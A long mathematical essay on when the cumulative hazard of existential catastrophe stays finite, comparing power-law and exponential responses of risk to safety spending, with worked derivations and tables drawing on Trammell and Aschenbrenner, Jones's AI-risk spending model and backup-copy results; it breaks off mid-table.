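# When cumulative catastrophe hazard stays finite: exponential and power-law responses to safety spending

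## Hazard rates, survival and the two decay laws

An existential catastrophe permanently ends human civilization, through extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A civilization that faces some chance of one every year can last indefinitely only if those chances shrink fast enough that their sum over all future time stays finite. Safety spending, which includes both money for pandemic detection and the output a society gives up when it bans a profitable but dangerous process, lowers the yearly chance. Growth in technology may raise it. Which effect is larger in the long run depends heavily on how the risk responds to spending, and two simple models of that response are a power law and an exponential.

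Economists came to the question by weighing growth against survival. Technology raises consumption, but some of it may also raise the risk of extinction, so concern for survival seems to favor slower growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) disputed that conclusion, arguing that richer societies will pay more for safety. To make that case, they had to work out when risk falls fast enough for permanent survival to be possible.

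### From the hazard rate to long-run survival

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Seen from today, the chance that civilization ends in the year 3000 is smaller than the hazard rate in that year, because it may have ended before then. In *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on statistics, Rodríguez defines the hazard as the probability that the event falls in a short interval, given that it has not occurred before, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as that length shrinks to zero. Because h is a rate and not a probability, it can exceed 1. For example, a constant hazard of 2 per year means an average wait of six months.

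Write S(t) for the probability that civilization survives to time t, with S(0) = 1. Over a short interval dt, survival falls by a fraction h(t)dt of whatever survival probability remains:

dS/dt = −h(t) S(t)

Divide both sides by S. The left side becomes the rate of change of log S, so log S falls at rate h. Add up those falls from time 0, where log S is zero, and exponentiate:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

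Now let t run to infinity. The integral of the hazard rate over all future time is the cumulative hazard, X, and the probability that the catastrophe never happens is the long-run survival probability:

S∞ = exp(−X)

X is not a probability either. An X of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of surviving forever, an X of 1 gives 37%, and an X of 5 gives 0.7%. No finite X brings the chance to zero, and an infinite X always does. Mathematicians say that the integral converges when it is finite and diverges when it is infinite, and the whole subject turns on that distinction. (In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version the hazard counts only catastrophes of human making, so a civilization that "survives" in their sense still succumbs to some natural disaster in the end.)

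Even ordinary events may never happen, and Rodríguez uses first marriage as an example. Some people stay single for life, so the cumulative hazard of marrying is finite, and S∞ is the share who never marry. An event that is certain to happen eventually, like an individual's death, must have a cumulative hazard that diverges.

The simplest case is a constant hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation has a present-day hazard of roughly 0.1% a year, chosen to match the figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. If the hazard stayed at 0.1%, it would add up to 0.1 over a century, and the probability of survival would be 90%. Over a thousand years that probability would be 37%, and over ten thousand about 1 in 22,000. With any constant positive hazard, the probability of survival eventually approaches zero, though it falls more slowly when the hazard is lower.

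This matters for arguments about growth. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, halting technology freezes the hazard at some positive level, and eventual catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that throws the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but the survivors would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. The abstract of a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) notes that a growing literature studies the tradeoff in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. That assumption holds only if the hazard is exactly zero when technology stops advancing.

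### The same result in yearly steps

People usually state risk as a chance per year, and then survival is a product. If the chance of catastrophe in year n is pₙ, the chance of getting through N years is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N)

Each extra year multiplies the probability of survival by a number no greater than 1, so the probability can never rise. As long as no single year carries a 100% risk, it levels off above zero exactly when the sum of the yearly risks, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is finite.

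To see why, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum of terms −log(1 − pₙ). When p is at most one half, −log(1 − p) lies between p and 2p. So the sum of the logarithms is finite whenever the plain sum of the risks is, and infinite whenever that is infinite. (If yearly risks above one half keep recurring forever, both sums are plainly infinite.)

Stanford University's *Survival analysis* notes that, in discrete time, exp(−sum) gives the correct survival probability only if the sum is of −log(1 − p) rather than of the hazards p themselves. Ten years at 10% a year have a plain sum of hazards of 1, which would imply 36.8% survival, but the true figure is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9%. For a century at 0.1% a year, the two methods agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Even when the methods differ, the plain sum is still an exact test of whether survival is possible.

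Two sequences of yearly risks, both falling toward zero, illustrate the test. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on through the inverse squares, the probability of surviving N years is (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which approaches one half. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, the probability is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero.

### The tail and the early years

If the hazard rate stays below some ceiling, however high, the hazard accumulated before any date T is finite because that period is finite. This holds even if T is a million years away, so whether the cumulative hazard X diverges depends only on the hazard rate after T.

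When the tail converges, the hazard in the early years determines how large S∞ is. If a civilization faces a hazard of 1% a year for a century, and the hazard then declines at 2% a year, the century contributes 1 to X, the tail contributes 0.5, and S∞ is 22%. If the hazard is instead 0.1% a year for the first century and then declines at the same 2% a year, X is 0.15 and S∞ is 86%. The tail converges in both cases, and the difference in survival comes entirely from the initial level of the hazard.

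S∞ is also a rather odd measure. A civilization whose hazard stays at one in a million per year forever has an S∞ of zero, but it is more likely than the 22% civilization to be alive at every date for about the next 1.5 million years. Convergence is the wrong test for anyone who cares about the next ten thousand years, because they should prefer the civilization with the constant hazard.

The tail condition matters to those who do care about the unbounded future, because civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard rate roughly dies away, though it could in principle keep spiking forever if the spikes get brief fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if the hazard rate is high now, a long future is possible only if the present is a temporary "time of perils", a view they credit to Carl Sagan and, among philosophers, to Derek Parfit and Toby Ord. They also concede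 the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. The mathematics gives no reason to expect that the hazard will die away.

### Why a hazard that falls to zero may still be fatal

Ord, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, says that humanity does not need to bring risk down to zero. It needs to bring this century's risk very low and "then keep gradually reducing it from there". That is right about zero, but "gradually" hides the difficulty. Let the risk per century be 1%, then 1/2%, then 1/4%, halving each time. The total is 2%, and S∞ is about 98%. Now let it be 1%, then 1/2%, then 1/3%, then 1/4%. This risk also falls every single century, but the total is infinite and S∞ is zero. (It takes something like 10³⁰ centuries for survival to drop to a half, so nobody would notice.)

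In continuous time the standard example is

h(t) = c/(1 + t)

with c a positive constant. The hazard accumulated by time t is c log(1 + t), which grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. Survival is therefore (1 + t)⁻ᶜ, and it goes to zero whatever c is. With time in years and c = 0.1, the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and falls to about 0.1% after a century and 0.001% after ten thousand years. Survival is 63% at a century, 40% at ten thousand years and 25% at a million. Catastrophe is certain, eventually.

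The expected lifetime of such a civilization is the area under its survival curve, a result that Rodríguez derives by integrating by parts. For this hazard the area is 1/(c − 1) when c is greater than 1, and infinite when c is at most 1. When c = 1, survival is 1/(1 + t), so half of these civilizations are gone within the first year and all of them eventually end. Their average lifetime is still infinite, because a tiny minority lasts so long that the average has no finite limit. An infinite expected lifetime therefore does not imply that permanent survival is possible, although a positive S∞ does guarantee an infinite expected lifetime.

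The 1/t hazard is also the borderline case in the family of hazards c/(1 + t)^κ. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, the total is finite only when κ exceeds 1, and then X = c/(κ − 1). In their model, a planner with one common type of preferences ends up at the borderline. S∞ falls continuously to zero as κ falls toward 1, so a civilization that barely meets the condition for a finite total has almost no better chance of survival than one that barely misses it. With c = 0.01, S∞ is 99% at κ = 2, 90% at κ = 1.1, 37% at κ = 1.01 and 0.005% at κ = 1.001.

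### Two ways for hazard to respond to spending

So far the hazard has been a function of time. It also depends on safety spending, s, which is an amount of resources. Two formulas describe how the hazard changes with s when everything else stays fixed.

Under a power-law response, the hazard is proportional to s⁻ᵝ, where s is safety spending and β is positive. Each doubling of spending cuts the hazard by the same proportion, which is 50% if β = 1 and about 29% if β = 0.5.

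Under an exponential response, the hazard is proportional to exp(−bs), where s is safety spending and b is a positive constant. Each added unit of spending cuts the hazard by the same proportion.

Both responses in the table start at a hazard of 1% a year with one unit of spending, and the values of β and b are chosen so that the second unit halves the hazard in both cases.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
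|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending doubles each step** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hazard, power law | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% |
| Hazard, exponential | 1% | 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.008% |
| **Spending rises by one unit each step** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hazard, power law | 1% | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| Hazard, exponential | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% |

The move from one unit to two is not enough to tell the responses apart. By eight units, the hazard under the power law is 16 times the hazard under the exponential, and the power law would need 128 units to match the exponential at eight. Both show diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, since each further unit removes less hazard than the one before. But a 1% increase in the budget always lowers the hazard by about β percent under the power law, whereas under the exponential it lowers the hazard by about bs percent, so the percentage reduction grows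 with the budget. Assuming that this continues at large budgets is very optimistic.

The response is exponential if each unit of money buys one more safeguard and each safeguard independently stops the same fraction of the disasters that reach it. This argument depends mainly on independence, and it fails if the safeguards share a weakness. The power law makes the hazard infinite at zero spending, so it can only describe a society that already spends something.

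Models of growth and existential risk have tended to use power laws. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner warned that eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk rises strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish fast. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* describes the hazard function behind that work as a power of total consumption multiplied by a negative power of total safety production. The critique calls this function a vast simplification with little empirical support, and notes that the values chosen for the two exponents are crucial to whether humanity survives in the model.

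Trammell and Aschenbrenner later used a different power law, in which the hazard depends on the share of potential output that society still consumes, raised to an exponent η (β in their notation). A society lowers that share by giving up consumption for safety, so η describes how the hazard responds as consumption shrinks. It is not the β of a power law in spending.

### Decay in spending and decay in time

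S∞ depends on the spending path, s(t), as well as on the hazard response. The two formulas give the hazard at each level of spending, but X is an integral over time, so calculating it requires s(t).

If spending stays fixed at any level, both responses give a constant hazard, so S∞ is zero. The exponential response may make that constant extremely small, which would delay catastrophe for a long time but not provide permanent safety. If spending grows at a steady percentage rate σ, the power-law response gives a hazard proportional to exp(−βσt), which decays exponentially in time. If spending grows only like log(1 + t), the exponential response gives a hazard proportional to (1 + t)⁻ᵇ, which decays as a power law in time. A claim that risk "falls exponentially" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether risk falls with spending or with time.

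In hazard-generating growth, technology or output, A, grows at rate g and raises the hazard in proportion to A^α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a small example with α = 1, in which safety measures multiply the hazard by (1 + t)⁻² whatever technology does. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls like (1 + t)⁻¹·⁵, so X is 2 and the chance of permanent survival, S∞, is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)¹·⁵, the hazard still falls toward zero, but only like (1 + t)⁻⁰·⁵, so X is infinite and S∞ is zero.

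## Derivations for a given spending path

The simplest way to find out when X is finite is to fix a spending path in advance and leave aside whether anyone would choose it. Suppose that technology A grows at a steady rate g. After t years, growth alone has multiplied the hazard by exp(αgt). Safety spending starts today at s₀ and follows a stated path s(t), and today's hazard rate is h₀. Under the power-law response, the hazard after t years is

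h(t) = h₀ exp(αgt) (s(t)/s₀)⁻ᵝ

and under the exponential response it is

h(t) = h₀ exp(αgt) exp(−b(s(t) − s₀))

We find X by substituting a spending path and integrating. We take h₀ = 0.1% a year, α = 1 and g = 2% from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. With these values, if a society never raised its safety spending, its hazard would double about every 35 years.

### Steady growth of spending under the power law

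If spending grows at a steady rate σ, then s(t)/s₀ is exp(σt), and the hazard becomes

h(t) = h₀ exp((αg − βσ)t)

Growth pushes the hazard up at rate αg, and spending pulls it down at rate βσ. If βσ is larger, the hazard decays exponentially in time and

X = h₀/(βσ − αg)

If the two rates are equal, the hazard stays at h₀ forever, and if αg is larger, the hazard grows without limit. X is infinite in both cases, so X is finite exactly when βσ exceeds αg.

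If β is 2, spending has to grow at more than 1% a year. (β is a different parameter from η, which is also 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.)

| Growth of spending, σ | Yearly decline in the hazard | X | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1.01% | 0.02% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1% | none | infinite | 0 |

As at the κ = 1 borderline, S∞ falls continuously to zero as σ approaches 1% from above. For a long time, a civilization whose spending grows at 1.01% would look much like one whose spending grows at exactly 1%. After a thousand years, 40% of civilizations at 1.01% would remain, compared with 37% at 1%.

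Dividing X by h₀ gives 1/(βσ − αg), the number of years at today's hazard that would carry as much risk as the whole infinite future. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008), which asks how anything from a data file to a civilization might last forever, uses the term "years at risk" for a very similar quantity based on the first year's risk. For the cases in the table, X/h₀ is 50 years when spending grows at 2% and 500 years when it grows at 1.1%.

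Small errors in β have a large effect on S∞ near the threshold. With spending growing at 1.1%, S∞ is 61% if β is 2 and zero if β is 1.8. With spending growing at 2%, the same error lowers S∞ only from 95% to 94%.

In a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner derived the case in which safety spending and the rest of the economy grow at the same rate. He assumed a "rule of thumb" economy that keeps fixed fractions of its workers and scientists in the safety sector. Since σ equals g, the condition reduces to β > α, where α is now the exponent on total consumption. If the exponents are equal, the hazard settles at a constant and catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner called equal exponents a knife-edge assumption and noted that earlier economists, including Martin and Pindyck, had made it implicitly by positing a fixed set of possible catastrophes, each of which a constant tax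 on consumption would avert.

When σ equals g, X becomes h₀/((β − α)g), so faster growth lowers cumulative hazard if safety spending keeps pace. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling g from 2% to 4% cuts X from 0.05 to 0.025. But if technology growth rises to 4% while safety spending still grows at 2%, βσ and αg are both 4%, and S∞ drops from 95% to zero. Whether faster growth raises or lowers cumulative hazard therefore depends on how spending responds, which a derivation with a fixed spending path does not determine.

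### Linear and exponential spending under the exponential response

Suppose that spending rises by a fixed amount k each year, so that s(t) = s₀ + kt. Under the exponential response the hazard is h₀ exp((αg − bk)t), and

X = h₀/(bk − αg)

as long as bk exceeds αg. This is the power-law result with bk in place of βσ. A fixed yearly increment does for the exponential response what compound growth does for the power law.

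The product b·s₀ measures how much the current budget reduces the hazard. If it is 0.1, the hazard is about 10% lower than it would be with no spending. The yearly increment k must then exceed a fifth of today's budget. An increment of 22% of today's budget gives X = 0.5 and S∞ = 61%.

The spending required depends on whether s is a yearly budget or a stock that builds up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models a period of rapid AI development, measures safety knowledge by how far it lowers the logarithm of the hazard. Adding log 2 to the stock therefore halves every later hazard, which is an exponential response with b = 1. In the paper's reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a cumulative hazard of log 4. An extra log 2 of knowledge from the start, with nothing else changed, would halve that total and lower the probability to 50%.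 If such knowledge never decays and each year's budget adds the same amount to it, the stock grows linearly under a constant budget, so X can be finite without any growth in spending. Under the power law, a constant budget is not enough, because the stock has to grow exponentially, and so does the budget that feeds it.

Now let the yearly budget grow at a steady rate σ. The hazard is

h(t) = h₀ exp(αgt − b·s₀(exp(σt) − 1))

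The term αgt grows linearly and exp(σt) grows exponentially. However small σ and b are, spending eventually overwhelms growth, and X is finite. To calculate it, substitute u = b·s₀·exp(σt). Then dt = du/(σu), and exp(αgt) is u/(b·s₀) raised to the power αg/σ. Write a for αg/σ and z for b·s₀, and take the constants outside the integral:

X = (h₀/σ) eᶻ z⁻ᵃ Γ(a, z)

Here Γ(a, z) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which DLMF's *§8.2 Definitions and Basic Properties*, part of an online handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as the integral of uᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵘ from z to infinity. When σ equals αg, a is 1 and the integral is simply e⁻ᶻ, so almost everything cancels:

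X = h₀/(σ·b·s₀)

With spending and technology both growing at 2%, the results are as follows.

| b·s₀ | Year of peak hazard | Hazard at the peak | X | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% a year | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 115 | 0.4% a year | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 230 | 3.7% a year | 5 | 0.7% |

The hazard peaks when b times the yearly increase in spending reaches αg. Before then, each year's increase in the budget is too small to offset that year's growth in technology. If today's budget removes only about 1% of the hazard, the peak is 230 years away, and the hazard climbs to 37 times its present level by then. Afterwards it falls faster than any exponential decay in time. More than 99% of such civilizations still perish, even though the cumulative hazard X is finite.

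With b·s₀ at 0.1 and spending growing at 2%, X is 0.5. Halving the growth rate to 1% raises X to 11 and lowers S∞ to about 1 in 60,000, while doubling it to 4% lowers X to about 0.1 and raises S∞ to 90%. Any exponential growth in spending keeps X finite, but a civilization choosing its budget would also need to know how large X is.

The examples for both responses now include one with X = 0.5, but the timing of the danger is very different. Under the exponential response, with b·s₀ = 0.1 and 2% growth in spending, 99.5% of the cumulative hazard falls in the first 200 years, and by year 300 the hazard is about one in 10¹⁸ a year. Under the power law, with β = 2 and 1.1% growth in spending, half of the cumulative hazard comes after year 347. Both civilizations have a 61% chance of lasting forever, but only the one with the exponential response could consider its survival more or less settled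 within a few centuries.

### Spending paths compared

The same calculation works for slower paths. In the table, "growth" means hazard-generating growth at a steady rate g, and the entries show when X is finite. The constants k, m and σ are positive.

| Spending path | Power law, no growth | Power law, growth | Exponential, no growth | Exponential, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: s₀ | never | never | never | never |
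| Logarithmic: s₀ + k ln(1 + t) | never | never | if bk > 1 | never |
| Polynomial: s₀(1 + t)ᵐ | if βm > 1 | never | always | if m > 1, or if m = 1 and b·s₀ > αg |
| Exponential: s₀ exp(σt) | always | if βσ > αg | always | always |

Under the power law, logarithmic spending leaves the cumulative hazard infinite even without growth. The hazard falls like a power of 1/ln t, which is slower than 1/t because t eventually outgrows any power of ln t. Without growth, polynomial spending of degree m gives a hazard like t⁻ᵝᵐ, so the cumulative hazard is finite only when βm > 1. With growth, the factor exp(αgt) outgrows every polynomial, so the cumulative hazard is infinite for any m.

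Backup copies of data are an example of the exponential response without growth. Eubanks imagines hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one drive a year and rebuilds any that fail, so n drives are running at the start of year n. The data perish only if all n drives fail in the same year, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. The data's chance of lasting forever is 28.9%, even though spending grows only linearly.

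Far fewer copies will do. If each copy has a probability μ of disappearing in a given period, independently of the others, the chance of losing all N at once is μᴺ, an exponential response with b = ln(1/μ). Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that logarithmic growth in the number of copies is enough if the base of the logarithm is smaller than 1/μ. With μ = 10% and log₁₀ t copies, the risk in period t is exactly 1/t, and eventual loss is certain. With log₅ t copies, the risk falls like t⁻¹·⁴³ and the total is finite. (Rounding to whole copies, or starting with a few extra, does not change this.) After a million periods, the failing path has six copies and the successful one has between eight and nine.

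These results assume that the danger to each copy stays constant. Under hazard-generating growth, where a civilization's technology becomes more dangerous at a steady percentage rate, logarithmic spending always fails, so safety through backup copies is no longer cheap.

### The borderline cases

Some hazards fall faster than 1/t but more slowly than 1/t raised to any power above 1, so the test based on κ does not cover them. *The Integral Test Part 2*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides by Forrest and Forrest, works through two examples, both starting at t = 2 and using the substitution u = ln t. The integral of 1/(t ln t) becomes the integral of 1/u, which is ln u, so the total up to time t is ln ln t − ln ln 2. This total grows without bound, but very slowly. The integral of 1/(t (ln t)²) becomes the integral of 1/u², and its total is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

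Multiplying each of these by 0.1 and measuring time in years gives three possible hazards for a civilization that begins in year 2.

| Hazard rate | Cumulative hazard by year t | Survival to year one million | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/t | 0.1 ln(t/2) | 27% | 0 |
| 0.1/(t ln t) | 0.1(ln ln t − ln ln 2) | 74% | 0 |
| 0.1/(t (ln t)²) | 0.1(1/ln 2 − 1/ln t) | 87% | 87% |

With a hazard of 0.1/(t ln t), survival takes about 10³⁰⁸ years to fall to one half, and it still goes to zero.

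Under the exponential response without growth, spending (ln t)/b produces a hazard proportional to 1/t. Adding (ln ln t)/b to the budget changes this to 1/(t ln t), and adding the same amount again changes it to 1/(t (ln t)²). Only the third budget keeps cumulative hazard finite, so only under that budget is catastrophe not certain. In year one million the three budgets are 13.8/b, 16.4/b and 19.1/b. If technology also grows at 2% a year with α = 1, each budget needs a further αgt/b to offset growth, or 20,000/b in that year. The differences between the three budgets are therefore very small compared with the spending needed to offset growth.

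No decline is the slowest that still gives a finite total, so adding ever finer logarithms never reaches one. For any hazard path h with a finite total X, let R(t) be the part of X that lies after time t. The hazard h/√R has a finite total of 2√X, but its ratio to h grows without bound because R shrinks to zero. Similarly, no decline is the fastest that still gives an infinite total. If h has an infinite total and H(t) is the hazard accumulated by time t, then h/(1 + H) is smaller than h by a factor that grows without bound, but it accumulates to ln(1 + H), which is still infinite in the limit.

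Sandberg and Armstrong use copies to show that no successful schedule is the slowest possible. Any such schedule can be slowed by waiting one extra period at some stage before adding the next copy, which lowers the chance of permanent survival but does not remove it.

### The least spending that keeps X finite

Although there is no cheapest sufficient path, there is a definite rate of growth that spending cannot fall much below. To find it, ask what spending would hold the hazard at h₀ forever. Under the power law the answer is

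s(t) = s₀ exp(αgt/β)

and under the exponential response it is

s(t) = s₀ + αgt/b

Each path narrowly fails to keep cumulative hazard finite, because the hazard stays constant. A small increase in spending makes it finite. Multiplying spending by (1 + t/100)^(2/β) under the power law, or adding (2/b) ln(1 + t/100) to it under the exponential response, lowers the hazard to h₀/(1 + t/100)². The cumulative hazard X is then 100 h₀, or 0.1, and the long-run survival probability S∞ is about 90%.

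In the power-law case with β = 2, spending on this supplemented path grows at 2% a year at first, slowing gradually toward 1%. Steady growth of 1% would give no chance of long-run survival. The condition that βσ exceed αg is therefore exact only for steady growth. When the growth rate varies, survival depends on whether spending rises far enough above the constant-hazard path, which can happen even as its growth rate falls back toward αg/β.

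Could a society get by with less through clever timing, with bursts of spending and long pauses? The average over time shows that it could not save much. Over the first T years the hazard averages at most X/T. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the average of ln h is no greater than the logarithm of that average. Putting in the exponential response and rearranging gives a lower bound:

average spending over T years ≥ s₀ + αgT/(2b) + ln(h₀T/X)/b

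The middle term equals the average increase along a path that rises by αg/b a year, so spending must grow at least linearly on average. Under the power law, the same argument applies to the logarithm of spending. Its average must be at least what it would be under steady growth at αg/β, plus a slowly growing term.

Safety spending also has to come out of output, so its growth rate σ can exceed output growth g only for a while. Under the power law, spending has to grow at about αg/β, which is affordable in the long run only if β exceeds α. Even if a society devoted its entire output to safety, the hazard would stay constant at β = α and rise at β < α. When β exceeds α, the share of output going to safety can shrink. It shrinks by 0.9% a year in the case with β = 2 and spending growth of 1.1%.

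Under the exponential response, safety's share of output can shrink to zero for any positive b and any α. On the earlier linear path, b·s₀ is 0.1 and the budget rises each year by 22% of its initial size. Spending grows faster than output at first, and its share of output peaks in year 45 at 4.4 times its starting level. A society that began by spending 1% of output on safety would need to spend 4.4% at the peak, while one that began at 25% could not follow the path. After a thousand years the budget is 221 times its original size, but output has grown by a factor of 485 million, so safety's share is about one two-millionth of what it was at the start.

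This result depends on b staying constant. If safeguards become more expensive or less effective as the economy grows, b falls. If b falls at rate θ, spending has to grow roughly like t exp(θt) for b times spending to keep up with αgt. When θ is at least as large as g, the required spending outgrows output, and cumulative hazard can't be kept finite even with an exponential response. Hazards that respond to the share of output spent, or that have a floor, need separate conditions.

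Sandberg and Armstrong consider copies whose individual risk falls as a power of 1/t, and conclude that the number of copies must still grow logarithmically if that power is below 1. Their formula for simultaneous loss gives a weaker requirement. If the risk to each of three copies falls like t⁻¹ᐟ², the chance of losing all three in one period falls like t⁻³ᐟ². The sum of these chances over all periods is finite, so three copies are enough and the number need not grow.

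Perpetual exponential growth is an idealization. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that nothing can spread faster than light, so the number of physical copies can grow at most like the cube of time, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually ends that growth too. Suppose that output and technology both grow like t³. Under the power law, spending a constant share of output on safety makes the hazard proportional to t^(3(α − β)). The total hazard is then finite only if β exceeds α by more than one third, whereas under exponential growth any excess is enough. Under the exponential response, the requirement becomes easier to meet, because the hazard-generating factor grows only like t^(3α) and logarithmic spending suffices if bk exceeds 1 + 3α.

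### The same present-day evidence under each response

We cannot determine which response is true by algebra, and present-day evidence might not be enough either. Suppose a perfect measurement showed that a small budget increase of 1% lowers the hazard by 0.1%. Under the power law, this means β is 0.1, which is far below the threshold when α = 1, so no affordable path offers any chance of permanent survival. Under the exponential response, the same measurement means b·s₀ is 0.1, and spending that merely grows with output gives a 61% chance.

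Doubling the budget would only weakly distinguish the two responses, since the hazard would fall by 7% under the power law and 10% under the exponential. A tenfold increase would reduce it by 21% and 59%, respectively. But even a clear result at ten times today's budget would not show what happens at a thousand times, and the convergence conditions depend on the response as the budget grows without limit.

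The mechanism behind the exponential response can also produce a power law if safeguards are correlated strongly enough. In the backup model, if a fraction r of the copies always live or die together and the rest are independent, the risk still falls exponentially with the number of copies, but b is multiplied by 1 − r. Sandberg and Armstrong allow that correlation could be severe enough that matching the safety of N independent copies takes exponentially more correlated ones. If M correlated copies are worth only ln M independent ones, the risk is μ raised to the power ln M, which equals M⁻ᵇ with b = ln(1/μ), a power law in the number of copies. Anyone arguing that safeguards multiply one another's effects therefore has to specify how their correlation changes as more are added.

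A derivation of this kind also gives no reason to expect that people will follow the path. On the exponential path with a 61% chance of survival, the safety budget grows by 2% every year, but the hazard also rises for the first 115 years, to four times its initial level. A government that judged its safety program by that record might well cut it just before the hazard began to fall.

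## Hazard that spending cannot remove

The convergence conditions so far assume that enough spending can push the hazard as close to zero as anyone likes. Suppose instead that the hazard has a floor f, a constant part that no amount of safety spending removes, and write r(t) for the rest. Survival to time t is then

S(t) = exp(−ft) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(u) du)

The first factor goes to zero for any positive f, so X is infinite and S∞ is zero. This holds whether r falls as a power law or exponentially in spending, and even if spending removes r completely tomorrow.

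Even a very small floor makes it impossible to survive forever. With β = 2 and spending and technology both growing at 2% a year, X was 0.05 and S∞ was 95% without a floor. Adding a floor of one in a million a year raises today's hazard from 0.1% to 0.1001%, a change far too small for anyone to measure. The probability of surviving to year 10,000 is still 94%, but the probability of surviving to year one million is 35%. Spending still matters because it determines how many civilizations get through the dangerous early period. Life expectancy in this example is about 950,000 years, compared with 1,000 years if the hazard stayed at 0.1%.

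Cumulative hazard can stay finite only if the part that spending cannot reduce declines on its own, fast enough that its total over time is finite. If technological growth raises this part, the outlook is worse than if it stayed constant.

### Jones's function for AI risk

An economic model of AI risk includes a term of this kind. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk from advanced AI as a single event at the end of a period lasting about a decade. The probability of extinction is

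δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−bx)

where x is spending during the period, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can eliminate, and b measures how effective spending is (b stands for the product αN in the paper). The removable part follows the exponential response, and (1 − φ)δ₀ remains however much society spends.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is 0.5 and the period is ten years. Jones sets b by assuming that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and each further year's worth of GDP would halve the removable risk that remains. He assumes these baseline values rather than estimating them from data on AI safety, and he varies φ from 0 to 1.

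He then asks how much a selfish person would want to spend, giving up consumption now for a better chance of living out the rest of their life. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption, so avoiding even a 1% risk of death is worth a lot of money. In the baseline case, this person would want to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, that spending totals 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates two thirds of the removable risk. The total risk that remains is 0.67%, including the 0.5% that spending can't remove.

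A larger irremovable part is a reason to spend less, because spending can then remove less of the hazard. If φ is 0.2, optimal spending falls to 5.9% of GDP and the remaining risk is 0.93%. When Jones drew the uncertain parameters at random ten million times, with δ₀ anywhere between 0 and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the draws it was zero.

None of this rules out permanent survival, because the risk comes only once. A single 0.67% risk adds about 0.0067 to X, and with no other hazards S∞ would be 99.3%. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (slides dated earlier than the paper they discuss), pointed out that the model is static and wrote down, but didn't solve, a dynamic version in which society faces a new probability of catastrophe in each period. The simplest case repeats the baseline decade forever.

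| Spending in every decade | Risk per decade | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival for 10,000 years | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | 0 |
| 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% | 51% | 1 in 800 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 61% | 1 in 150 | 0 |

Nearly all the cumulative hazard comes from the part that spending cannot remove. If GDP grows at 2% a year, society keeps spending 15.8% of it, and the effect depends on the amount spent, the removable hazard totals about 0.6% over all future decades. The irremovable hazard adds 0.5% every decade.

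Jones's result is about whether large spending is worthwhile over a limited period. He does not claim that the decade repeats, and it may well not repeat for AI, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.5% as a permanent hazard.

### When safety depends on the share of output

A floor can also appear in a formula that has no separate term for it. Let q be the share of output that goes to safety, and suppose the hazard is proportional to exp(−Bq), where B is a positive constant. Because q can't exceed 1, the hazard can never fall below exp(−B) times its level with no spending, even though the formula looks like the exponential response. A power law in q also has a floor, which it reaches at q = 1.

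With Jones's numbers and φ = 1, all of the risk is removable in principle. If the effect depends on the share of GDP spent, spending the entire GDP for ten years would halve the risk ten times, from 1% to about one in 100,000 per decade, or one in a million per year. But people would starve, because nothing would be left for food.

If growth generates hazard, the floor rises. With α = 1 and g = 2%, ten halvings of the hazard offset 347 years of growth. After that, the hazard is higher than it is now, even if all output goes to safety. In the earlier derivation for amounts, this corresponds to b falling as fast as output grows, which is where an exponential response stopped being enough.

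Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function also depends on a share, q, and is proportional to A^α(1 − q)^η. It has no floor, because the hazard falls to zero as q approaches 1. The table compares their function at η = 2 with an exponential in q that has the same slope at zero spending, with technology held fixed in both columns.

| Share of output spent on safety, q | Hazard with (1 − q)² | Hazard with exp(−2q) |
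|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
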